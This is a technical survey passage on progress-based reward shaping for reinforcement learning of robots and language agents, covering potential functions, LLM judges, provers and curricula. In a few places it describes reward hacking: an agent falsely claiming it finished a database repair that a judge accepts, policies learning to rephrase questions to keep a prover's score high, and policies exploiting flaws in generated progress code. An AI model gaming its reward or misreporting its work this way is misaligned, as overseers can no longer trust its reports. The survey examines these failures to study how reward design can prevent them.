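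The table shows the percentage of problems that STP-Lean, one of the two models, solved within 64 attempts. ProofNet is a benchmark of undergraduate mathematics.

| Training | MiniF2F | ProofNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7 | 19.1 |
| Outcome only | 57.9 | 19.0 |
| Outcome and tactic scores | 59.2 | 19.0 |
| The same, without the first-error rule | 58.2 | 18.3 |

The gain over outcome-only training on MiniF2F is a modest 1.3 points, with standard deviations of about half a point. There is no gain on ProofNet. The other model improved by 0.4 and 0.9 points over outcome-only training.

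Kim and Yun relate their scores to shaping with an ideal potential, the probability that the proof so far can still be completed, which drops to zero at the first error. They don't claim policy invariance, and their scores couldn't provide it. The same opening tactic scores 1 if the proof later succeeds and −0.05 if it later fails, whereas a change in potential depends only on the states before and after the step.

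### Steps that are hard to measure

Gathering information is necessary but often changes no files. The retail task's graph begins with inspecting the sources, but all nine nodes describe the output. An agent that spends ten turns working out how the records are damaged stays at Φ = 0. A designer could give credit for opening the right files, but a program can't easily check whether the agent noticed what was wrong with them.

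Progress checks miss unsaved results for the same reason. Hu and colleagues describe an evaluation task in which the model had to list certain algebraic groups. Their untrained 27-billion-parameter model had found the right groups by step 118, but it used its remaining turns on a program to verify them and never wrote the answer file, so it scored 0.

Some repairs lower Φ before they raise it. Suppose the agent in the earlier example, with scores of 1, 0.6, 0.9 and 0, deletes its table of product names to rebuild it properly. Deleting the table lowers Φ from 0.55 to 0.25, because the loaded sales lose their credit too. Rebuilding it perfectly raises Φ to 0.725. The agent gains overall if it finishes, but if it runs out of turns before rebuilding the table, it ends with less than if it had kept the bad one. This could easily happen with weak models. In Hu and colleagues' tests, 52% of the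 untrained model's rollouts used up their text limit before submitting.

Many tasks have several good solutions. Agents that produce the same files by different methods end with the same Φ, but their values of Φ along the way can differ greatly. Φ rises gradually for an agent that saves a table after each stage. If an agent writes a single script that does all the work in memory, Φ stays at 0 until the script saves its results.

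Designers can avoid this difficulty by prescribing more of the solution. One engineering task from the same method asks the agent to control the temperature of a simulated building. The instructions specify the software, model type and controller settings precisely enough that the grader can compare nine output files with its own, to within 0.0001. An agent that designed a different controller would lose marks even if it kept the building equally comfortable.

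Careful work on a wrong approach is perhaps the hardest case, because each step can look sound. In another of Hu and colleagues' evaluation tasks, the agent had to find the lowest-energy state of a quantum system. The untrained model computed the energy in two ways and found that the results agreed almost perfectly. Both computations used the same faulty table, so they gave −17.03 when the correct value was about −12.78. Comparing the result with the correct value exposes the mistake, but a rule that rewards cross-checking would have given the model credit.

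Kim and Yun found a similar problem in a failed attempt at a question from the 2019 International Mathematical Olympiad, which asks for all functions on the integers that satisfy a certain equation. Their trained model substituted nine pairs of small numbers into the equation, simplified the results, and called a tactic that only works for linear integer arithmetic. It failed because the goal involved an unknown function. Lean marked this call as the first error, although the earlier substitutions were unlikely to lead to a proof. Because the substitutions were valid steps, they received the same −0.05 as a useful step in a failed proof would have.

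### Whether errors are easier to detect than progress

Li and Shi argue that real environments are *asymmetric verifiers*, which means that a program can detect bad moves in them reliably and with little compute but usually can't certify progress. A rule can often detect a bad move from only the action and the state just before it, such as when the agent is about to overwrite a file it has never read. Certifying progress requires knowing what a good solution still needs, and working that out may be as hard as the task itself.

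Li and Shi support this with a benchmark of airline customer service. A rule can stop the agent from changing a ticket the airline doesn't allow it to change or charging a card that isn't in the customer's profile. Several permitted changes usually remain, and the hard part is working out which one the customer wants. A rule that could decide this would have to contain the answer to the task. In their experiments, rules based on the airline's policies came close to the best results of outcome-only training but didn't beat it on average.

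On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, Li and Shi penalized destructive commands such as deleting whole directories. The agent made 0.66 destructive moves per attempt, compared with 3.71 after outcome-only training, and about three times as many productive moves. The two success rates were about 10% and 12%, a difference well within the variation between runs. The penalties made the agent safer, but there is no sign that they brought it closer to completing the tasks.

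Rules of this kind can also take little effort to write. Li and Shi replaced the hand-written rules for their chain of file operations with three general ones, based on error codes and on whether each tool reads, changes, checks or submits something. The agent learned almost as efficiently.

However, error detection can miss mistakes and penalize correct actions. In one of Li and Shi's test environments, the agent must request access before writing to a protected file. If it doesn't, the write has no effect but still returns a success message. A rule can catch the failed write only if the designer knows about the access requirement. And a rule against deleting tables would penalize an agent for removing a badly built one, even when that is the right way to repair the database.

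TEV-GYM is the strongest counterexample to the claim that checkers can't certify progress. Its scorers can do so because the designers had the answer before they created each task, and each task has essentially one correct result. The asymmetry between detecting errors and certifying progress therefore depends less on how the two differ than on whether a correct result is available for comparison. Lean, by contrast, checks every step of a proof with complete precision, but a theorem can have many proofs, and until someone finds one, there is no finished proof to measure progress against.

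Most real tasks don't come with such an answer. For software projects, the fraction of tests passed is a partial substitute. Hu and colleagues chose tasks whose correct result they could construct in advance, and excluded those that involve live services or open-ended requests to improve something. A generator can't work backwards from the best possible version of a program, or from a phone call whose outcome depends on what the other person says.

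## Progress estimated by language, vision and value models

When nobody knows the correct result in advance, a model can estimate progress. A language model can write a program that measures it, a vision model can compare images, and a judge model can check off subgoals while an agent works. Another approach is to estimate how much each step changes the chance of success, regardless of visible progress. All of these estimates contain errors, and how much harm an error does depends on how the reward uses the estimate.

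### Progress functions written by a language model

A robot simulator tracks the position of every object, so a short program can measure progress once someone has decided what to measure. In *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) use GPT-4o to make that decision. The prompt for their system, PRM4RL, lists the simulator's variables as Python code and describes the task in a sentence. GPT-4o writes a list of subtasks, such as moving to an object and grasping it. It also writes two functions, one that identifies the current subtask from the state and one that computes progress. Progress is the number of completed subtasks plus a score from 0 to 1 for the current one, so halfway through the third subtask it should be 2.5.

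The robot learns from the change γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) and a bonus for success, and its policy also receives a description of the current subtask. Zhang and colleagues tested this on ten tasks from MetaWorld and five from ManiSkill, two collections of simulated tasks for robot arms, with five training runs per task. The robot succeeded almost every time in two of the harder tasks, picking an object out of a hole and standing a peg upright, compared with less than 15% of the time using the other methods tested.

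A generated progress function can contain errors even when training with it succeeds. Zhang and colleagues print a generated function for picking up an object and carrying it to a goal, and it has at least two errors. While the hand approaches the object, the function divides the hand's distance from the object by that same distance, so progress stays at 0 however close the hand gets. When the object reaches the goal, progress falls from above 2 to 1.

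Such errors don't change which policies are best under strict potential-based shaping, because that guarantee holds for any potential. Zhang and colleagues claim this guarantee, but their statement of the theorem omits the condition that the potential be zero at the end of an episode. The omission matters more when episodes end early, because the final potential is discounted less. At γ = 0.99, the final potential discounted back to the start is 0.7% of its value for an episode of 500 steps and 61% for one of 50 steps.

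In another experiment, the robot received Φ itself as a reward at every step. The success rate rose at first and then fell, while the total reward kept rising. The function as printed would produce this effect, because it gives more than 2 per step for holding the object just short of the goal but only 1 per step for delivering it.

*Automated Rewards via LLM-Generated Progress Functions* (Sarukkai, Shacklett and colleagues, 2024) uses such code in a way that depends less on its exact numbers. Its system, ProgressCounts, gives GPT-4 Turbo the simulator's variables, a one-sentence task description and a few helper functions for distances and rotations. The generated code returns one or more measures of progress and indicates whether each should rise or fall. ProgressCounts sorts these values into about 1,000 bins and rewards the robot for reaching bins it has rarely visited. The bonus is proportional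 to 1/√c, where c is the number of visits so far, so the hundredth visit earns a tenth as much as the first.

Sarukkai and colleagues tested this on Bi-DexHands, a set of 20 tasks for a pair of robot hands. The table shows the average success rate for each of three rewards.

| Reward | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Visit bonus, with bins based on progress | 0.59 |
| Progress itself | 0.45 |
| Visit bonus, with generic bins | 0.34 |

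Rewarding progress directly failed completely on a kettle task where the visit bonus reached 0.83, but it did better on a few others, including one of the catching tasks. The first row averages five runs per task, and the other two use a single run. Sarukkai and colleagues did not test strict shaping with the same progress functions, so the table compares a visit bonus only with the cruder method of rewarding progress directly.

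ProgressCounts also did slightly better than Eureka, a system in which a language model writes and revises whole reward functions. ProgressCounts needed four training runs per task to find a good policy, compared with 80 for Eureka. A visit bonus is easier for the language model to specify because the bins only have to separate states that matter for the task, and the model doesn't have to set a weight for each kind of progress.

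The progress function still has to measure the right things. Without the helper functions, the model averaged an object's speed into its progress measure for a catching task, and the success rate fell from 0.76 to 0. When the model set the bin boundaries itself, it estimated the range of values incorrectly for a task with a cup, and the success rate fell from 0.97 to 0.

A visit bonus isn't a change in a potential, so the invariance theorem doesn't cover it. But its influence fades as the robot revisits the same bins, while a reward for progress itself stays the same size throughout training.

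### Comparing images

Generated code needs exact coordinates, which a camera doesn't provide. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, build a potential from images instead. They give a vision-language model, which can process both pictures and text, a short description of the goal and two images from the robot's attempts. The model picks the image that is closer to the goal or reports no difference. A small network then learns a score r for each image that predicts these choices:

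P(image i is closer than image j) = e^r(i) / (e^r(i) + e^r(j))

The potential is 0.9 times the sigmoid of r, so it lies between 0 and 0.9. This is below the task's reward of 1, so reaching the goal still earns a positive reward. The potential is zero in terminal states. Every 4,000 steps, Müller and Kudenko collect 20 new comparisons and then recompute the shaping rewards for stored experience.

They used small models that run on a single graphics card, and many of the labels were wrong. Across 10,000 comparisons per task, accuracy ranged from 48% for opening a drawer to 75% for opening a microwave, while always choosing the first image would have scored 49.5%. One of the two models chose the second image at least 80% of the time. Because the images are in random order, this bias narrows the gap between their scores without favouring either one.

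Even so, robots learned faster with this shaping than without it on all seven tasks, though only slightly faster on the two where the labels were no better than chance. On a button-pressing task where the labels were 59% accurate, they also learned faster than with a hand-written dense reward. Müller and Kudenko compared this shaping with adding a score learned from such labels directly to the task's reward. Adding the score directly worked about as well as shaping on two tasks, but on three others it interfered with learning a good policy.

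To isolate the effect of wrong labels, they replaced the vision model with a program that gave correct labels a chosen fraction of the time. In 20 runs per setting on a door-opening task, learning was clearly faster when at least 60% of the labels were correct. With fewer than half correct, robots did worse early in training than those trained without shaping, because the potential pushed them away from the goal. But they still learned to open the door, even when every label was wrong. This is good evidence that, with strict shaping, a bad score only slows learning.

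Of the methods in this section, this one comes closest to meeting the theorem's conditions. It uses the potential form with a matching discount factor and a terminal potential of zero, although the potential changes during training. Müller and Kudenko cite the extension of the theorem to changing potentials, but that extension does not cover recomputing old rewards with the latest potential, as they do.

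### Milestones and subgoals checked by a model

Language agents leave a written record of their actions that another model can read. In *World Potential Model*, Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether seven ordinary pretrained models could recognise how much of a task an agent had completed. They used ALFWorld, which has household tasks described in text, and ScienceWorld, which has simple science experiments. Given two partial attempts at the same task, the models identified the one that was further along with an average accuracy of 92.5%.

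This figure probably overstates how well such judgements work for shaping, because in ALFWorld Zhao and colleagues left out pairs with nearly equal progress. A shaping reward compares the states before and after a single step, which usually differ very little.

To turn the judgements into a potential, a model reads the task description and one successful attempt by an expert, then writes an ordered list of milestones, each with a progress value. In one example, finding a cup is worth 0.10, picking it up 0.25 and carrying it to the sink 0.40. During training, the same model reads the agent's record and picks the highest milestone the agent has reached. Across the seven models and both environments, this choice was correct 74.7% of the time, compared with 15% to 20% for random guessing. The method needs an expert solution for every training task, but not an exact result to compare the agent's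 work with.

Zhao and colleagues then trained three language models in each environment, both with milestones and with ordinary GRPO on the outcome alone. Milestones gave a higher success rate in all six comparisons, by 3.1 to 8.3 percentage points. The largest gain, from 66.4% to 74.7%, was for a 7-billion-parameter model on ScienceWorld.

Some of this gain may not come from the milestones. GRPO gave every action in a rollout the same advantage, while the new method scored each action separately and discounted later rewards. A version with separate scores but no milestones would have shown how much the progress estimates added.

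Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their reward is not policy-invariant. They keep the terminal potential and use two different discount factors, 0.99 in the shaping formula and 0.9405 when adding up the rewards. They chose this mismatch deliberately because it favours early progress. An agent that reaches the halfway milestone on its first step earns about 0.19 more than one that reaches it ten steps later, even if both end in the same state. This bonus is small compared with the outcome reward of 10 when some rollouts succeed, but when every rollout in a group fails, such differences are the only signal.

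Wang and colleagues train web agents without an expert solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes subgoals from the task description and the current page, guided by two examples for each type of website, and then judges which ones the agent has completed. In about 84% of random pairs of one successful and one failed attempt, the successful attempt has the higher share of subgoals judged complete. These attempts came from an agent trained with the method, so the judgments remained informative after training.

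The subgoals are less reliable as a checklist. About 79% of attempts that completed every subgoal succeeded, but only 60% of successful attempts completed every subgoal, because agents sometimes found another route. An agent that takes a valid shortcut can therefore get less credit than one that follows the expected path.

Wang and colleagues train their progress network on labels that rise in a straight line from one subgoal to the next. If an attempt completes the first two of three subgoals at steps 2 and 4 and ends at step 9, the label is 0.5 at step 3 and about 0.87 at step 7. The labels come from successful attempts and never fall, so the network gets no examples of lost progress, such as an agent emptying a shopping cart it had filled correctly.

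A model with 12 billion parameters completed 43.0% of 165 web tasks when trained with a reward based on changes in predicted progress. The same model completed 35.1%, or about 13 fewer tasks, when trained with WebRL, an earlier method based on outcome rewards. Like the milestone reward, the progress-based reward is not policy-invariant.

### Progress as a change in the chance of success

In a mathematical argument, the most useful step may complete nothing that a judge could check off. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, therefore define progress as the change in the probability of reaching a correct answer. They estimate this probability with a second policy μ, called the *prover*, which tries to finish the solution many times from a given point. The progress made by step a in state s is

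A^μ(s, a) = Q^μ(s, a) − V^μ(s)

where V^μ(s) is the prover's chance of success before the step and Q^μ(s, a) is its chance afterwards. Setlur and colleagues train a model to predict this difference and call it a *process advantage verifier*. The policy π that they want to improve then learns from

Q^π(s, a) + α A^μ(s, a)

The first term is the policy's own chance of success after the step, and α sets the weight on progress.

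Scoring a step by how much it changes the probability of success separates the quality of the step from the quality of the position it started from. Suppose a step in one attempt lowers the probability from 0.60 to 0.55, and a step in another raises it from 0.20 to 0.40. A search that keeps only the partial solution with the higher probability would keep the first attempt, although the step in the second made more progress. Adding the change to the score makes the search more likely to keep the second.

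The prover has to differ from the policy being trained. If they are the same, the progress term is α(Q^π − V^π). V^π is only a baseline, so the combined signal reduces to (1 + α)Q^π, which trains the policy in the same direction as the outcome reward alone.

A very weak prover fails before and after nearly every step, so measured progress is close to 0. Measured progress is also close to 0 with a very strong prover, because its chance of success stays close to 1 even when the policy merely restates the question or makes a small mistake.

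One way to get a prover of intermediate strength is to let the policy make K attempts and keep a correct one, if any. If a single attempt succeeds with probability q, this *best-of-K* prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)^K. The table shows how well it separates a useless step from a useful one.

| Policy's chance after the useless and the useful step | Difference at K = 1 | At K = 4 | At K = 32 |
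|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 and 0.01 | 0.009 | 0.035 | 0.244 |
| 0.1 and 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.416 | 0.034 |
| 0.6 and 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.024 | 0.000 |

A large K helps when the policy rarely succeeds, but it obscures the difference between two steps when the policy often succeeds. The best prover therefore depends on the problem and changes as the policy improves. If the policy has no chance of success after either step, the difference is 0 for every K.

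Setlur and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much one update improves the policy. The bound rises with the variance of the prover's progress scores across the steps the policy might take, and falls if the prover and the policy disagree about which steps are good. By this measure, a weak prover can help a stronger policy if its scores distinguish well between the policy's steps. The proof assumes exact probabilities and a table of states.

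In a toy experiment, they trained a small network to write sequences that contain a hidden pattern of five tokens. With a suitable prover, the network reached 100% accuracy in 350 iterations, while training on the outcome reward alone was ineffective. Only provers of intermediate strength helped. With weaker or stronger provers, the progress scores were close to 0 in most states, as expected from the argument above.

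They then used Google's Gemma models, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, on competition mathematics problems. A search that used progress scores to extend the most promising partial solutions was over 8% more accurate than generating complete solutions and choosing among them with an outcome model. Best-of-4 was the best prover for the smallest model, ahead of best-of-2 and best-of-32. The largest model did better with the 9-billion-parameter model as its prover than with itself.

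In reinforcement learning on the two smaller models, training with progress scores raised accuracy by more than 7% over outcome rewards and reached the same accuracy with about a sixth as many samples. The smallest model was the best prover for both. The policies surpassed it within a few updates, but its scores continued to help.

Setlur and colleagues present their reward as related to potentials, but it does not meet the conditions of the invariance theorem. Suppose each step received credit for all the progress that follows. After the last step, the prover's chance of success is simply the outcome, so the sum from state s to the end would be

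outcome − V^μ(s)

This is the outcome reward with a baseline, so it would train the policy in the same direction as before. Setlur and colleagues instead credit each step only with its own change. That gives the policy new information, but it can also lead the policy to favor steps that score well under the prover over steps that do better on the task.

For example, a step might begin an advanced method that the prover can finish more reliably than the policy. It raises the prover's chance of success from 0.4 to 0.7 but lowers the policy's from 0.2 to 0.1. With α = 1, this step scores 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4, while a step that leaves both probabilities unchanged scores 0.2. Training would favour the step that halves the policy's chance of success, at least until the policy learned to use the method.

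### How errors behave under training

An accuracy test before training covers only the states in the test set. Training then moves the policy towards states with high scores, including states whose scores are too high. Suppose an agent repairing the sales database falsely claims that the product names are now consistent, and the judge scores the claim as true. If only 1 rollout in 100 contains such a claim, the judge will look accurate in a test. But if the claim raises the reward, the agent will learn to make it more often.

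Under strict shaping, the agent loses the unearned credit when the judge corrects its mistake or when the episode ends. If the reward keeps the final progress, as Zhao and colleagues do, a mistake about the last state is never corrected. Rewarding the score itself is worse, because the agent collects the unearned credit again at every step. Setlur and colleagues saw this kind of failure when they rewarded a strong prover's chance of success instead of the change in it. The policies learned only to rephrase the question, which keeps the prover's chance high without bringing the policy closer to an answer.

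The type of error also matters. Generated code makes the same mistake every time the robot reaches a given state, so a policy can learn to exploit it, but a person can also find it by reading a few lines. The vision model's mistakes vary from one pair of images to the next, and the network trained on its judgments partly averages them out. Errors about subgoals are harder to average out because a judge using the wrong plan will undervalue the same good shortcut every time.

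Many language agents also cannot use strict potential-based shaping, the safest form of reward, because group-relative training with one score per rollout cancels it out. Müller and Kudenko's robot experiments could use labels barely better than chance because the potential had no lasting influence on which policy was best. A language agent trained on final progress needs more accurate progress estimates, particularly for the states in which its attempts end.

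Updating the score during training can correct some errors. Müller and Kudenko keep labelling images from the robot's recent attempts, and Wang and colleagues keep training their progress network on new ones. This helps if the network has generalised badly to new states, but not if the model that supplies the labels repeats its mistake. Zhao and colleagues keep their evaluator fixed. Setlur and colleagues also keep their prover fixed. They expect that updating it along with the policy would increase their gains, but they did not test this.

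## When partial progress is reachable enough to teach

A language agent can learn nothing from a progress function even when the function is accurate. Group-relative training compares rollouts of the same task, so a score has an effect only if it differs between them. If a coding agent never makes a test pass, every rollout scores 0, however well the tests measure progress.

### What remains when every rollout fails

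Li and Shi derive a condition for useful progress rewards from the variance within a group. Let each rollout's reward be R = O + βΦ, where O is the outcome reward, Φ is the progress at the end of the rollout, and β is a weight. The variance of the reward within the group is

Var(R) = Var(O) + β² Var(Φ) + 2β Cov(O, Φ)

When every rollout in a group fails, O is 0 for all of them, so the first and last terms are 0 and only β² Var(Φ) remains. The group then produces an update only if its rollouts end with different amounts of progress. When every rollout succeeds, a progress function usually adds nothing, because a completed task has Φ = 1.

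In the repair task, a lot depends on how hard the first stage is. Suppose the agent tries the four stages in order, once each, and submits as soon as one fails. Each of the last three stages succeeds half the time. The table shows what happens in groups of eight rollouts as the first stage gets harder.

| Chance of completing the first stage | Groups with no success | Groups whose rollouts differ in progress |
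|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 60% | 99.6% |
| 1 in 10 | 90% | 57% |
| 1 in 100 | 99% | 8% |
| Never | 100% | 0% |

In the first row, the outcome reward gives no update for 60% of groups, but the rollouts within almost all of these groups differ in progress. A typical all-fail group might have four rollouts that complete nothing, two that complete one stage, one that completes two and one that completes three. GRPO gives these rollouts advantages of −0.83, +0.12, +1.07 and +2.02, respectively. In the third row, rewarding progress raises the share of useful groups from 1% to 8%, but each useful group still takes about 100 rollouts.

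When every rollout in a group fails, GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels β. If one rollout completes the first stage and the other seven complete nothing, that rollout gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a lone complete success would get. Updates in standard GRPO therefore depend on whether progress differs between rollouts, and hardly at all on how much it differs, so a judge model's small random errors can cause full-sized updates. Variants without the division, such as Dr. GRPO, make smaller updates when the differences are smaller.

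Rewarding partial progress doesn't help if every rollout makes the same amount of it. If an agent always completes the first three of four stages but never the last, every rollout earns 0.75 and the group gives no update. The agent can learn from the score only at stages where it sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails.

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tests what training does when rewards don't vary across attempts at the same problem. It uses 190 mathematics problems that a small model had either solved in all 512 attempts or failed in all 512. The advantages vanished, and the penalty for drifting from the reference model dominated the updates.

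### Testing a progress function before training

Li and Shi propose measuring the variance before training. The designer runs the untrained policy several times on each of a few tasks, scores the rollouts with the progress function, and computes the variance of the scores for each task. *SCOPE-RL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler summary, the share of tasks whose rollouts don't all earn the same reward. The last column of the table above gives that share.

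The result depends on the policy as well as on the progress function. In the related setting of policy-gradient training with learned reward models, *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that training improves the policy slowly if the reward varies little under the initial policy, even when the reward model is accurate. The same reward model can give high variance for one policy and low variance for another, so a designer has to run the test on the model they intend to train.

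Li and Shi ran it on 48 tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs from open-source software, choosing bugs that can be fixed by changing a single file. The natural progress function is the fraction of the failing tests that the agent's change makes pass. Two thirds of the tasks have only one failing test, so the fraction is identical to the outcome reward on those tasks. On the remaining third, Li and Shi collected 156 rollouts from a 30-billion-parameter model, and all of them scored 0.

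They conclude that partial progress is unreachable here and that this progress function would give no gradient. The sample supports a slightly weaker claim, because if the rollouts were independent, 156 zeros would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.9%. At that rate, 14% of groups of eight would contain rollouts that differ in progress. The result is also weak evidence about stronger models. In Hu and colleagues' runs on similar repair tasks, Gemini 3.6 Flash succeeded in nearly half of its attempts.

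Hu and colleagues' retail database task would easily pass the same test, because progress differed within every group even though every rollout failed. Every outcome reward is 0 in both tasks, so they can be distinguished only by measuring progress.

To see whether the test predicts how much a dense reward helps, Li and Shi measured the variance for models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on tasks that differed in how rare success was. The variance rose with model size and was highest where success was rare but partial progress was common. The gain from training on a dense reward was about zero for software repair and for the weakest models, where the variance was also about zero. For the 4-billion-parameter model on a chain of file operations, the final success rate was 0.34 with the dense reward and 0.01 with the outcome reward.

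Li and Shi interpret this as a threshold, with no benefit until partial progress is common enough. But they could not get results for the middle of the range, because small-scale training often collapsed to zero under both rewards. The few cases near the extremes are not enough to tell a threshold from a gradual rise.

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a first training run whose reward stayed at 0 for 156 steps because the model never solved the task. Verma now checks before training that rewards differ within some groups, and recommends tasks that the untrained model solves between 20% and 80% of the time. That range makes sense for an outcome reward, but with a progress function, a task with a success rate of 0 may still be usable, as the retail database task shows.

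A model can learn even when few of its groups are useful. In another of Verma's runs, which trained a 32-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, about 70% of the steps produced no update. Verma had drafted the order to stop the run before noticing that the model was learning steadily from the other steps. How much variance is enough therefore depends partly on how many rollouts the designer can run.

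### One task that progress credit helped and one it didn't

Partial progress is reachable in Li and Shi's chain of file operations. The agent can list, read, write and delete files, run tests and submit, but it succeeds only if it completes all four stages. Rule-based credits and penalties reduced the share of training iterations that produced no update from 65% to 8%, with no extra rollouts.

With the rules, success on new tasks started rising immediately. With the outcome reward alone, it stayed near its starting level for most of training and caught up only at the end. In these runs, the denser reward reduced the number of rollouts needed but didn't lead to a better final policy.

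The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of crediting progress, because the rules credited the agent for meeting a requirement but also penalised it for overwriting a file it had never read or submitting a change it had not tested. Some of the variance within groups came from these mistakes. When Li and Shi removed the credit and kept the penalties, more iterations produced no update and final success was lower, so the credit did contribute.

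Variance can also disappear during training. In some early runs on this task, the policy collapsed to the same output in every rollout. The rollouts then all earned the same reward, so the policy had no way to recover. Li and Shi avoided this with a more stable optimiser and a check that stopped runs when the outputs became too uniform.

In their protected-file task, a write fails silently unless the agent has requested access, and the agent must read an access-control file before making that request. The agent was unlikely to discover this step. The untrained model never read the file, even when the prompt stated the rule.

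The model did not learn to solve this task under any reward. The outcome reward produced no updates, with or without resampling. Progress credit produced updates in 24% of iterations, but success stayed at zero. The rules gave credit for reading the access-control file, but no rollout read it, so training could not reinforce that step. The updates came from differences in other actions.

Li and Shi used the rules to generate one correct attempt and added it to training. After that, the agent solved new versions of the task every time. The demonstration gave the policy some chance of reading the file, and the rewards could then make it more likely to do so.

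### Why differences in the score are not enough

On the access-control task, 24% of iterations had an update, which shows that variance is necessary but not sufficient. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, found the same on a graph puzzle. The model receives a list of connections that form a star, with ten branches of ten nodes each leaving a central node. It must write out the path from the centre to a given node at the end of a branch. A reliable method is to follow one branch to its end and, if that is the wrong node, go back and try the next.

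They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters that never found a correct path in training. They compared four methods:

- Dr. GRPO with the outcome reward
- VinePPO, which scores each step by the change in the policy's own chance of success
- the progress reward of Setlur and colleagues, which measures that change with a separate prover
- a method that encourages varied answers, in the hope that one of several is correct

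All four ended with a success rate of zero. The implementations seem sound, because all four solved a smaller puzzle with three branches of three nodes, where the untrained model succeeded about 20% of the time.

The two dense rewards gave no signal at first because the estimated chance of success was 0 before and after every step. A count of completed stages doesn't have this problem, since an agent can complete a stage without being able to finish the task.

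Prakash and Buvanesh then tried provers that could solve the puzzle. Given four attempts, a prover trained on smaller graphs with five branches of five nodes solved the large puzzle about 65% of the time, and one trained on a mixture of small and large graphs solved it about 85% of the time. About 50% of steps received a non-zero progress score with the first prover and about 60% with the second, but the policy still never solved the puzzle. Its answers often degenerated into repeating the same characters or words until the text limit.

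Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the provers were too different from the policy. Steps that help a trained prover may not help a model that can't yet search a graph. Their provers may also have been too strong. If each attempt succeeds independently 65% of the time, at least one of four attempts succeeds 98% of the time, so a good step can raise that chance only slightly.

Random error may have contributed too. Prakash and Buvanesh estimated each chance of success from only three attempts. If the true chance is 1/2 both before and after a useless step, the two estimates will still differ 69% of the time. The fact that half the steps got a non-zero score is therefore weak evidence that the scores were informative, and the training gave them a weight of 5.

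Verma had a similar result with simpler rewards. Verma trained a 14-billion-parameter model on about 280 SWE-bench tasks, with extra rewards for activity such as running commands and changing the code. These rewards eliminated the groups in which every rollout scored 0, and the last version of the run stayed stable for 146 steps. But the average reward stayed flat, only about 5% of rollouts passed any test, and the model fixed no more bugs than before. The differences in reward between rollouts reflected how active the agent was, which had little to do with whether it was getting closer to a repair.

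Even a reward that points towards success can do harm if it is weighted too heavily. In an experiment in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, updates from a dense reward stayed closely aligned with the direction that raises accuracy, but at a high weight the model ended 12.4 percentage points behind outcome-only training.

The score has to reinforce actions that make success more likely. It does this in the repair task because each stage depends on the one before. If the first stage succeeds once in 100 tries and the other three each succeed half the time, the agent completes the whole task once in 800 attempts. If training makes the first stage reliable, the agent completes the task once in eight attempts and begins to learn from the outcome reward as well. In the access-control task, even if the agent learned every other good habit, its chance of success would still be zero.

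### Adding easier tasks

A designer can also change the tasks instead of the reward. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) shows that if a policy succeeds with a small probability p, a group of G rollouts contains both a success and a failure with probability about Gp. With groups of eight, raising p from 0.1% to 1% raises the share of these useful groups from 0.8% to about 8%. What the model learns on easier tasks can therefore matter a great deal on hard ones, even if it raises the success rate there only slightly.

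Adding easier puzzles worked for Prakash and Buvanesh where dense rewards had failed. They trained the model on an equal mixture of the original puzzle and graphs with five branches of five nodes each, which it could sometimes solve. The model learned to solve the original puzzle too, with only the outcome reward and no change to the algorithm.

Two other kinds of easy graph didn't help. With two branches of five nodes, the model learned to explore two branches and then answer, which is rarely enough when there are ten branches. With five branches of two nodes, it learned to look up the answer in the list of connections and showed no sign of going back to try another branch. In both cases the average training reward levelled off near 0.5, because the model solved the easy half of the mixture and none of the hard half.

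An easier task helps if solving it requires the same method as the hard one. For the sales database, one month of records with few errors would still require all four stages. A version that only required removing duplicates would be easier, but it would teach the agent to submit after the first stage.

It isn't always obvious beforehand which easy tasks are suitable. Prakash and Buvanesh avoided having to choose by mixing the original puzzle with all three kinds of easier graph in equal parts, and the model learned to solve the original. They tested only one small model on one kind of puzzle, so it is unclear how well this would work for tasks such as programming, where a useful method is harder to identify.

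The easier tasks must themselves be reachable. *A Model-Driven Approach for Developing Families of Reinforcement Learning Environments* (2026) reports results for six environments of increasing difficulty. Agents that started from any of the first four and worked upwards all reached 100% success on the hardest. An agent that started from the fifth never succeeded, and neither did one that trained only on the hardest.

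The gains have been smaller on programming problems. In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation* (2026), a teacher model wrote easier versions of hard problems to form chains from easy to hard. Training on complete chains brought only modest improvements, which depended on how the curriculum mixed the difficulty levels. The paper also cites evidence that continued training on problems a model can already solve may slow its progress on harder ones.

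### Turning a hard problem into checkable steps

Liu and colleagues combine an easier version of the task with a progress score. Before training, a teacher model breaks each mathematics problem into a series of sub-questions with checkable answers. The policy first attempts the original problem eight times. If fewer than half the attempts succeed, it tries again with the sub-questions, but not their answers, included in the prompt.

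A correct answer to a sub-question earns credit only if all earlier answers are correct, so the model can't earn credit by guessing a later answer after getting an earlier one wrong. With four sub-questions, a rollout that answers the first two correctly and fails the third earns 0.25. One that answers all four correctly but gets the final problem wrong earns 0.5, and a completely correct rollout earns 1. Rollouts that fail the final problem can now earn different rewards.

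Liu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 2,400 problems and measured its average accuracy on four mathematics and science benchmarks.

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Outcome reward only | 55.8% |
| Sub-questions for every problem | 58.5% |
| Sub-questions for problems chosen by a fixed difficulty label | 58.9% |
| Sub-questions where the current policy usually fails | 65.9% |

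With the last method, the share of groups with an update also stayed higher than with outcome-only training. Most of the method's gain depended on giving the sub-questions only where the current policy needed them. A problem that is unreachable at the start may become solvable later, and a fixed label wouldn't reflect that change.

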